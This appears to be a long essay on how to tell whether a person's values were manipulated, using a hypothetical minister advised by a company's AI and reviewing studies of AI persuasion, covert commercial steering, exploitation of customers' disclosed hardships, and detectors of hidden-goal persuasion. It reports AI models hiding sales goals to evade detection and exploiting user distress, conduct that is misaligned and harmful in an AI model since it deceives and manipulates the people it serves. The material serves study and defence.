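Some countries have concluded that a fixed wait does too much harm. The Netherlands abolished its compulsory five-day wait for abortion in 2023, leaving the woman and her doctor to decide how much time she needs. In 2021 Canada dropped a ten-day wait for assisted dying for patients whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. These patients could spend the wait in severe pain or lose the capacity to consent before it ended. Legislators who remove these waits accept that a few people may act on a wish that would have passed, so that many others with a lasting wish are spared the delay.

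Medical waiting periods can also fail people who are under pressure. A woman whose partner is pushing her towards an abortion goes home to him during the 72-hour wait, and a dying man whose children want their inheritance may see them more often than usual while he waits. When the door-to-door rule works, it is partly because the customer spends the three days away from the salesman. A private conversation with a doctor or nurse may help someone under pressure at home more than a three-day wait.

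### What it means when few people change their minds

A low rate of cancellation or withdrawal is weak evidence that nobody was manipulated. Take the earlier example of 1,000 officials who changed their position, 20 of them through manipulation. Suppose that all of them must wait a month before acting, and that 20% of the manipulated officials and 2% of the others reconsider in that time. These rates are invented, but they favor waiting periods by making manipulated officials ten times as likely to reconsider.

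| | Manipulated (20) | Honest (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider during the wait | 4 | 20 |
| Go ahead | 16 | 960 |

Of 1,000 officials, 20 of whom were manipulated, only 24 reconsider. Sixteen of the 20 victims go ahead, and they make up 1.6% of everyone who does, barely less than the 2% of officials who were manipulated at the start. Changing one's mind also doesn't show much about any one person, since five in six of those who reconsider were never manipulated. An honest official may have found a better argument during the month.

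The figures would look better if manipulation usually worked through a burst of pressure. A waiting period is good at filtering out haste, anger and the influence of someone who has just left the room. A minister who agreed to a bill at midnight after hours of lobbying might well withdraw her support within days. But the justice minister's views changed over seven months, and much of the adviser's influence on her had already lasted far longer than any ordinary cooling-off period.

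Parliament would learn more from a waiting period if it also changed what she was exposed to. She could spend the month without the adviser, hear the best case against detention from people with no stake in the company, and then be required to confirm the bill in her own words. If she dropped the bill, parliament still wouldn't know whether she had escaped the company's influence or yielded to her critics, but it would have a reason to look at what the adviser had been telling her.

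## Whether the person still endorses the change after reflection

In a test of reflective endorsement, the tester tells the justice minister what the company did, since she wouldn't learn this just from spending a month without her adviser. After a delay, away from the suspected influence and knowing how her view of detention changed, she says whether she approves of the change. Christman's later theory of autonomy relies on much the same question.

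A person can hold a value without approving of it. The minister might still favour detention but wish she didn't. She passes the test only if she still favours it and is content with how she came to favour it.

The delay lets temporary states pass, such as fear after an attack or the pleasure of being called a realist. Legal waiting periods mostly rely on delay alone. Isolation stops the adviser from renewing its influence during the delay. Disclosure tells her what happened. If she believes she read a fair sample of cases but the company picked them, she can't judge how she reached her view until she learns this.

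Switching off the adviser isn't enough to isolate the minister from its influence. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes simulations in which 80 AI agents argued for the opposing side in a simulated population and then left. Opinion did not return to where it would have been without them, because the simulated people kept influencing each other. The lasting shift was 1% when the agents left early and 5.5% when they stayed three times as long. Real people may behave differently, but a minister who spends a month with aides who have been using the same adviser isn't isolated from its influence.

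Calm, informed reflection is not a neutral standard either. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that many fields define a person's true interests as what they would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. Those conditions already reflect a preference about which judgements should count. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. The minister might say that she properly understood detention only when she met a victim's family, and that after a quiet month she had gone numb again.

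### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Franklin and colleagues distinguish meta-preferences, which are about which preferences to have, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one comes to have them. A tester could ask about both before any influence begins. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on the cooking. He might be glad to acquire the taste from a good cook but object to acquiring it through hypnosis.

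Before she first used the adviser, the minister could have written down which ways of changing her mind she would accept. She might have accepted evidence she had asked for, arguments from judges, and visits to victims. She might have ruled out an adviser that chose its examples to move her, even if she ended up grateful. The tester could then compare what happened with what she wrote, and also ask how she feels about it now. If she approves of the change but the process broke her rules, her approval deserves less weight.

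A record of this kind improves on a baseline of her values because it doesn't tie her to her old position on detention. But she may not foresee every method, and her rules may be hard to apply, since every adviser chooses some examples over others and a persuasive friend does it on purpose. People can also be wrong about which influences they will be glad of, as Diana was about her personal trainer. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Mild unease about how the adviser argued would be a poor reason for the minister to discard a firm conviction.

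Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems ask for consent before showing people something likely to change their preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They concede that a system could get around this by changing people's meta-preferences first. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, because walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. They say it is an open question how easily a system could change meta-preferences.

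### When the manipulator changes the standards too

The most serious objection to the test builds on Weimer's point that a thorough manipulator would leave the minister grateful for the influence. If the company has changed only her views on detention, she can judge the change by her other values. If it has changed those values too, the tester can ask whether she approves of them, but she will answer by some further standard, which the company may also have changed. However many times the tester asks, the tester can't be sure that she is answering by a standard the company left alone.

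No experiment has changed a person this thoroughly, but some have moved attitudes that people rely on when they reflect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first of their four experiments, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after an AI argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 after one argued against it, so the participants who were misled by an AI came to trust AI more. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that conversations with an AI raised intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, and that the full gain remained 14 days later. More humility should make someone better at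 reflection, but it is unknown whether a conversation could lower it as easily.

The usual reply is that real manipulation changes only some of a person's values. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. The minister may still hate being manipulated, and she may remember a constituent whom the police once held for weeks by mistake. If she thinks about detention with these in mind, she may notice that her new view doesn't fit with them.

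Some evidence suggests that AI influence leaves such mismatches. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people, most of them young, rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an undeserving relative. After talking with a chatbot that argued for leniency, they judged the acts less immoral, but the severity of the punishment they wanted did not change significantly. Someone who noticed that gap might ask what had changed one judgement and not the other. But people don't always punish in proportion to wrongness, so the gap may not have felt like a conflict to any of the participants.

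The reply holds only if the person has enough intact values that bear on the question and matter more to them than the new one. If preventing attacks has become the minister's main political aim, she may resolve the conflict by deciding that she was sentimental about her constituent. She also has to look for conflicts, and someone asked to "reflect" can easily end up justifying their view instead. In the Swedish experiments with reversed survey answers, people moved further towards a false answer when they had to explain it. A tester would do better to ask her for the strongest case against her bill than for another defence of it.

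Slow manipulation weakens the reply further, because a changed belief can affect related beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) followed up 872 people who had believed conspiracy theories about the assassination of Charlie Kirk, some of whom had talked with an AI that argued against those theories. One to two months later, about 12% of the change in those beliefs had carried over to beliefs about a different shooting, and 19% to belief in other popular conspiracy theories. If the minister's view of detention gradually changed her views on policing and the courts, she would have fewer conflicts between her views to notice after seven months than after one.

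A value change that involved no manipulation can also leave a person with conflicts. A new vegetarian, for example, may still love the smell of bacon. A conflict is therefore a reason for the minister to think harder, but she can't conclude much about the company from it until she knows what the adviser did.

### How long persuasion lasts

The delay is useful only if the effects of manipulation fade faster than those of honest persuasion. Most of the evidence comes from short conversations with an AI.

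The best-known result comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and an AI spent about eight minutes answering that evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%. In the first of two experiments, the researchers contacted people again after 10 days and after two months and found no significant rebound. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the researchers had found inconsistencies in their data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In a notice for the journal's publisher, Phelan mentions inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows from a coding error. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044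 people, in which the reduction is still about 20% and still present at two months.

Political persuasion fades more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the study of 76,977 people that Bengio and colleagues describe. When some participants were recontacted a month after discussing a British political issue with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

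*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, and 5 to 10 months later resurveyed 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade.

| Who did the persuading | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later |
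|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In a separate experiment, the AI got people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

It isn't clear why the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted so much better. Perhaps a specific rebuttal of the evidence for one theory stays relevant, while people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration from all sides. The follow-ups also came at different times. None of these experiments resembles seven months of evening conversations, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the real effect of persuasive AI may depend on how often people talk with it.

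These results give no reason to think that honest persuasion lasts longer than dishonest persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an AI with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories, most of them false, by 13.6 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The difference was not significant. In the British experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. These are immediate effects, and there seems to be no long-term follow-up that directly compares accurate with misleading persuasion.

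The experiment by Teng and colleagues comes closest to testing this for moral judgements. Following a fixed rule, the chatbot argued for leniency when a participant rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness when the rating was below it. Average ratings went from 7.5 to 7.0 in the lenient conversations and from 3.2 to 4.4 in the strict ones, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. So the changes lasted even though the direction of the chatbot's argument did not depend on the merits of each case. The sample is small, with 26 people in the strict comparison. The rule also always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice, though the researchers report further analyses that rule this out.

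If the minister still favours detention after a year, the tester has learned that her view is stable, but not whether a good argument or a convincing lie persuaded her.

### What happens when people learn how they were misled

Disclosure may not be enough, because people often adjust a belief too little after learning that its basis was false. *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes an experiment in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received scores unrelated to their performance. After the experimenters explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, students who had received high scores still rated their ability higher than students who had received low scores did. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. When the experimenters also explained perseverance itself, the students' mistaken views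 generally disappeared. A tester could likewise warn the minister that a belief can persist after the evidence for it has been discredited.

Later experiments mostly use news stories. In a well-known version, people read about a warehouse fire. An early report says that paint and gas cylinders were in a closet, and a later one says that the closet was empty. People who remember the correction may still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. This is the continued-influence effect, which *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (2026) defines as information continuing to affect memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction. McIlhiney, Gignac and colleagues (2023), in *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*, describe two proposed causes. People may fail to update their memory of the event, or fail to suppress the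 old information when it comes to mind.

Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't eliminate it. They differ on how much remains. *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) combined 52 samples and found that a large effect remained. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found that the average remaining effect was very small.

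Both identify conditions that make corrections less effective, and the minister's case meets most of them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly and when time had passed before the correction. Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persists more when people have come up with their own reasons for believing it. The minister trusted her adviser, heard from it for seven months and then wrote a bill. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether retracted allegations still affect impressions of people, possibly because a retracted claim persists only when it fits with everything else someone has learned. The minister might therefore find it easier to give up one invented case than an account of why attacks happen that makes sense of all the other cases.

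A detailed correction can work well if it comes quickly. In a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation, so the correction went beyond restoring participants' earlier view and persuaded them in the opposite direction. But the researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, and *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) found that a correction did much less to reduce people's reliance on misinformation after a delay. The minister should therefore answer again some weeks after the disclosure.

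General warnings seem to do less. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports experiments on one-sided writing suggestions with 2,582 participants. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling participants that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, but it is hard to say that they should have resisted, since the AI was persuading them mainly with evidence.

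A warning about political loyalties had more effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which was instructed to be truthful and to argue for the view most economists hold. Those who first read that its training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party were harder to persuade, even though the argument was probably sound.

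If the tester tells an honest minister only that the company behind her adviser runs detention centres, she may disown her bill out of embarrassment, even if the adviser's arguments were good. If the tester also shows her the cases and figures that the adviser left out, she can weigh that evidence as well as the company's motives.

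## Tracing which inputs produced the change

Anyone who wants to show the justice minister which cases and figures her adviser left out must first find out what it showed her. Provenance tracing is the search for what produced a change in someone's values, and it has five steps.

1. List what the minister read, heard and discussed, including briefings, meetings and conversations with the adviser.
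2. Date the change as closely as possible, using her speeches, drafts, messages and any questionnaires about her values.
3. Pick out the inputs about detention that reached her before the change or while it was under way.
4. Find out who was behind each of them and what they stood to gain.
5. Judge whether each input gave her reasons to weigh or got around her judgement.

Dating the change still leaves many inputs to check. Suppose the minister takes in 40 articles, briefings and conversations in an ordinary week. If she answers a questionnaire every six months and her answers shift between two of them, about 1,000 inputs came in between. With monthly questionnaires, there would still be about 170. Most have nothing to do with detention, but a tester looking for a culprit will probably find something suspicious among 1,000 inputs. An input that came before the change also may not have caused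 it. For example, a terrorist attack might have both changed the minister's mind and led her to ask the adviser about detention.

### Asking people what influenced them

Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably say what changed their minds, so asking the minister would be quicker but may not identify the cause. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed dozens of experiments in which people failed to mention, or denied, what had affected them.

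In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be no help. All of them said the twirling weight had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had.

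Nisbett had seen something similar in an experiment with Stanley Schachter. People who believed a dummy pill would give them palpitations and trembling hands tolerated electric shocks with four times the current that others would accept, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of 12 said they had made that connection. In a typical answer, one participant said he had built radios as a boy and might have got used to shocks. When the researchers explained their theory, participants tended to find it interesting and to think it probably applied to other people.

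Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by picking a plausible cause. They are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The minister would probably name an attack or a striking statistic, because those do change ministers' minds. She probably wouldn't name the order in which the adviser presented its cases. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a study in which shoppers strongly favoured whichever item of clothing lay furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

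Philosophers still dispute how much follows from this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about. People may know what they were thinking without knowing what made them think it. A tester can therefore treat the minister's account as decent evidence of what she was thinking, and look elsewhere for the cause.

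### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on AI writing assistants show the same lack of awareness in a setting closer to the minister's. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggested text from a language model set to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant moved people about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

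Only 10% of people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These figures are approximate because Jakesch and colleagues asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced some of them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran the larger experiments in which warnings about the assistant's bias did not help. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News, participants' attitudes moved almost half a point towards the AI's side on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

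Researchers can find some of what the writers missed in a log of what appeared on screen. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment. The odds that someone wrote about a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, were about four times higher if the assistant had suggested anything on it. The odds were still 1.65 times higher when the analysis counted only words that people had typed themselves. Some of this association must come from people's writing influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun to write. But people were randomly assigned an assistant, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistant therefore did affect what people wrote about.

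The researchers also interviewed 19 new participants while replaying their writing sessions to them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Another participant denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. Yet people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so the suggestion still determined their subject. A log of only the accepted text would miss this. A tester would need a record of everything the minister's adviser displayed, including the drafts the minister rejected.

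### Steering people towards a book

Companies have a motive to sell things through AI advisers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, April 2026) reports two randomized studies with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

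| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with no disclosure | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

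Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero. Only 22.3% of participants perceived any bias when the chatbot persuaded without disclosure, and 14.6% did when it was also instructed to hide what it was doing. Those who noticed bias in the undisclosed version were usually right about which books it favoured, so most detection failures came from not noticing any bias.

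The warning and labels roughly doubled detection accuracy but didn't significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the label without connecting it to how the chatbot talked about the books. Telling participants about the sponsorship afterwards also made little difference. About a third had kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and after they were told, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

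The chatbots rarely invented anything. When they persuaded users without disclosing it, they praised almost every sponsored book in superlatives or emotional language, so the study can't show how much the praise mattered. They also disparaged unsponsored books, attaching caveats to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones and describing them perfunctorily 42 points more often. Conversations in which the chatbots did this more were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. The researchers could measure the difference because they knew which books were sponsored. Someone reading the minister's transcripts might find a warm account of detention and a cautious one of electronic tagging, and would have to know a good deal about tagging to judge whether the caution was fair.

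The studies covered only one short session and a low-stakes choice, but they suggest that a minister's failure to notice any steering is poor evidence that there was none.

### Tools that inspect the conversation

If people rarely notice steering, a tester can examine the transcript instead of the person. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026), Jiang, Li and colleagues tried to detect AI assistants that exploit a weakness the customer has mentioned. In their example, an airline passenger says that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no instruction to promote the voucher, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline gave it hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the passenger's shortage of money as the reason.

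The researchers wrote 540 scenarios of this kind. They recorded which of two options each model preferred without instructions, then made the other option the company's goal. They collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so.

They then trained detectors to distinguish pushes that exploited what the customer had disclosed from ordinary sales talk. On test sets split evenly between the two, the best detector was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training averaged at most 62%.

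The training covered four situations: distress, lack of money, lack of knowledge and having nobody to ask. The minister's fear of failing to prevent an attack isn't one of them. Detectors did worse on a situation missing from their training, scoring 73 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 84 for detectors trained on the same number of examples from all four.

Detectors had more trouble telling whether a push came from the company's hidden goal or from the model itself. On the same scale, they scored 95 when models pursued the goal openly. When models were instructed to hide it and sound neutral, the score fell to 61, and to 53 for commercial models absent from the detectors' training data. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised that last score to 84. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could instead require companies to register their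 commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

These results cover only single replies, in English, to invented customers with two options. A platform could run such a detector over real chats, as researchers already do with other classifiers on large collections of transcripts, but the reliability of its flags would depend on how common exploitation is. If 2% of sales pushes exploited a weakness, and the detector correctly classified 83% of those and 83% of the rest, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The minister's adviser could also spread its influence over seven months of replies, none of which looks exploitative on its own.

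Revealing manipulation during the conversation may help more than labels on products. In the October 2026 experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half used an interface that tagged manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant phrase, explained how it might affect the reader and named the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale, 78% less than the 15.3 points among people without the interface.

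The interface displayed the tactic that the manipulative AI had chosen before writing each reply, so there was no detection accuracy to measure. When the researchers tried a classifier that had only the text, it barely agreed with two human annotators who labelled 100 replies. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other. No group saw false tags, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted honest advice just as firmly if the interface had tagged it as manipulative, as an unreliable detector often would.

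### Records kept in advance

Tracing is much easier if somebody kept records during the change. Some already exist for ministers. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Other records cover lobbying, foreign influence and the origins of images and documents.

| Record | What it usually contains | What it leaves out |
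|---|---|---|
| Log of AI conversations | Dated questions and answers | The company's hidden instructions, sources the AI found but didn't show, and chats on other accounts |
| US lobbying reports | The client, the fees, the bills and issues, and the agencies or chambers of Congress contacted | Which officials the lobbyist spoke to and what they discussed |
| Britain's register of consultant lobbyists | The clients for whom consultants contacted ministers or top civil servants | Lobbying by a company's own staff, and what anyone discussed |
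| US foreign-agent filings | The foreign client, contracts, payments, political contacts and materials distributed | Domestic influence, and agents who should have registered but didn't |
| Content Credentials, a technical standard for media files | A signed history of a file, such as the device or software that made it and later edits | Whether the content is true, and why someone chose to send it |

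A lobbying report might reveal that the company behind the adviser wanted a detention bill, which would help with the tester's fourth step. But legislators wrote lobbying laws with human lobbyists in mind, and a company that influences a minister through software may have no contact to report. Foreign-agent filings help only if a foreign interest is involved, and some governments have used similar laws against their critics. Content Credentials could show that a photograph the adviser presented as last week's attack is older. But many websites strip this data from files, so its absence proves little.

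Only the conversation log records what the adviser told the minister. It should also include the company's instructions and the version of the model on each date, since either could change from one day to the next. As with the record of her values, the company should not hold the only copy. If the company also published a short digital fingerprint of each day's log, anyone could later check whether the log had changed, but not whether it was complete originally.

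The minister could help by writing down her own thoughts before each conversation with the adviser. The tester could then see which ideas were hers and roughly when the adviser's ideas began to appear among them. Science News reports that Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, now turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

### Where tracing runs out

Even a complete log may not contain any single conversation that noticeably changed the minister's mind. If 200 conversations each moved her by a hundredth of a standard deviation in the same direction, together they moved her by two standard deviations. The tester can handle this by treating everything from the adviser as one input. That is harder if the company also funds a think tank, briefs newspaper columnists and sponsors conferences, because the tester must first trace all of these back to the company.

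People can also pass on influence without knowing it. The company might persuade a retired judge whom the minister has trusted for years, and he might then sincerely argue for detention over dinner with the minister. He has nothing to gain and isn't on any register. To trace his view, the tester would have to investigate what he had read and whom he had met. If each person involved has ten important sources, the tester would have 100 people to investigate at the second step and 1,000 at the third.

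True statements can mislead as well. Suppose a country held 1,000 suspects in preventive detention, which stopped ten attacks, but 300 of those suspects had planned nothing. An adviser could describe the ten attacks over ten evenings, and every sentence would pass a fact-check. The tester needs the other 990 cases to expose the selection, and they won't be in the log. Every adviser has to leave most things out, so the tester also needs some idea of what a fair selection would include.

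Keeping these records intrudes on privacy. A minister's conversations with an adviser may contain half-formed ideas, constituents' troubles and worries about her health. If she knows that others may read them, she may stop thinking aloud or move to an account that nobody logs. A future manipulator who stole the log would also learn which arguments and fears affect her most. One compromise is to seal the log and let a tester read only the parts about detention, and only when other evidence justifies an inquiry.

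Finally, a tainted source can still give a good argument. The company may have steered the minister for money and still shown her sound evidence that detention saves lives. Rejecting that evidence because of its source would be a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The tester can give the adviser's evidence, along with what the adviser left out, to people who have never used the adviser and don't know where the material came from. If they find the case for detention convincing, parliament still has good reason to investigate the company, but its involvement alone is no reason to reject the bill.

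## Estimating what the person would have valued without the influence

Even if the justice minister got all her arguments for detention from the company's adviser, she might have come to support it without them. Suppose her support rose from 2 to 7 on a ten-point scale over the seven months, and there was a terrorist attack in the third month. Colleagues who had shared her old view and never used the adviser went from 2 to 5 on average. Her support rose 5 points, but it is probably only 2 points higher than it would have been without the adviser. A counterfactual comparison is meant to estimate that 2-point difference.

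People's values change for many reasons other than manipulation. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that values differ between generations, that older people care more about meaningful relationships, and that scarcity makes people favour immediate relief. They also cite research in which the wording of a question affected the preferences people reported. A tester who questions the minister every month should therefore ask her colleagues the same questions just as often. Otherwise, the questioning itself could account for part of the gap between her answers and theirs.

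### Predicting the natural shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a six-step method for making a version of this comparison for systems that choose what people see online.

1. Collect records of what a recommender showed each user and what the user picked.
2. Train a model on these records to infer each user's preferences at each moment. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how they lead to choices: people usually pick what they like most, but not always.
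3. Use the model to simulate how users' preferences would change under a different recommender, including one that nobody has released yet.
4. List some "safe shifts", meaning changes that seem unlikely to be a problem.
5. Measure how far users of the new recommender would depart from the safe shifts.
6. Train a recommender with a penalty for such departures.

The researchers used two safe shifts. One was no change at all, which they call very crude. The other was the natural preference shift, which is how someone's preferences would develop without the recommender's interference. Ideally, this would be the shift of a user who could see everything available and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such users exist, so the researchers approximated it with the shift under a recommender that picks content at random.

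They measure the departure as

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t]

x_t describes the item the user picks at step t, u_t is the user's preferences at that step, and s_t is the preferences they would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences. E averages over the ways things might go, and Σ_t adds up the steps. If Finley values a jazz video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 without the recommender, that video adds 0.7 to D. The formula counts only items the user picks. If an adviser made the minister stop caring about prison conditions and never raised the subject, the change would not affect D.

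A large D is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove harm, since any list of safe shifts will leave out many good ones.

The researchers then tested recommenders that maximised engagement either over a whole series of choices (long-term) or only at the next choice (short-term). The table shows the total value of what users picked, scored using three different sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Users' preferences at the time | Their initial preferences | Their natural preferences |
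|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by getting users to enjoy things they would otherwise have slightly disliked. The penalty largely prevented this, but cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalized versions predictably score better in the last two columns, because the researchers trained them to. Users' preferences also shifted under the random recommender, but in the opposite direction from the shift under the unpenalized ones, so comparing users only with their past selves would have been misleading.

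All of these users were simulated, because the researchers needed to know users' true preferences to check the method and could never know them for real people. They used an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, and they set up the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not how much any real recommender changes people.

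Even in the simulation, the learned model made large errors. It estimated the long-term recommender's score under natural preferences at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized version above the unpenalized one, which is enough for choosing between recommenders, but its estimates would be a poor basis for telling an individual user that a recommender had changed their tastes.

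The minister's case is harder still because her adviser had been at work for months before anyone thought of testing. For a single user, Carroll and colleagues suggest using one model to estimate the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. Neither model has access to a real example of the same person under both recommenders, and some information about the user's original state of mind is permanently lost.

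### Without the adviser, but with what instead?

In their later work on Bob and the conspiracy videos, Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as any difference between how a person changes and how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. They admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to pin down in practice, and advise extra caution when it is. It is hard to pin down for the minister, because without this adviser she would have asked a civil servant, her party or another company's AI, and each of them has a slant.

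Random content isn't chosen to persuade, but nobody chooses their reading at random. A random sample also reflects the slant of whatever is available. If the company's think tank wrote most of the recent articles on detention, a random sample would favour detention, and the adviser would look harmless by comparison.

A group of people the minister trusts would be more natural, but the result would then depend on who is in the group. Suppose the tester flags her if her support, now 7, is more than 2.5 points above the estimate of what it would have been without the influence.

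| Basis of the estimate | Estimated support without the adviser | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her past self | 2 | 5 | Flag |
| Colleagues who never used the adviser | 5 | 2 | Pass |
| Random articles on detention | 4 | 3 | Flag |
| Advice from her party's security experts | 7 | 0 | Pass |
| Advice from civil liberties lawyers | 2 | 5 | Flag |

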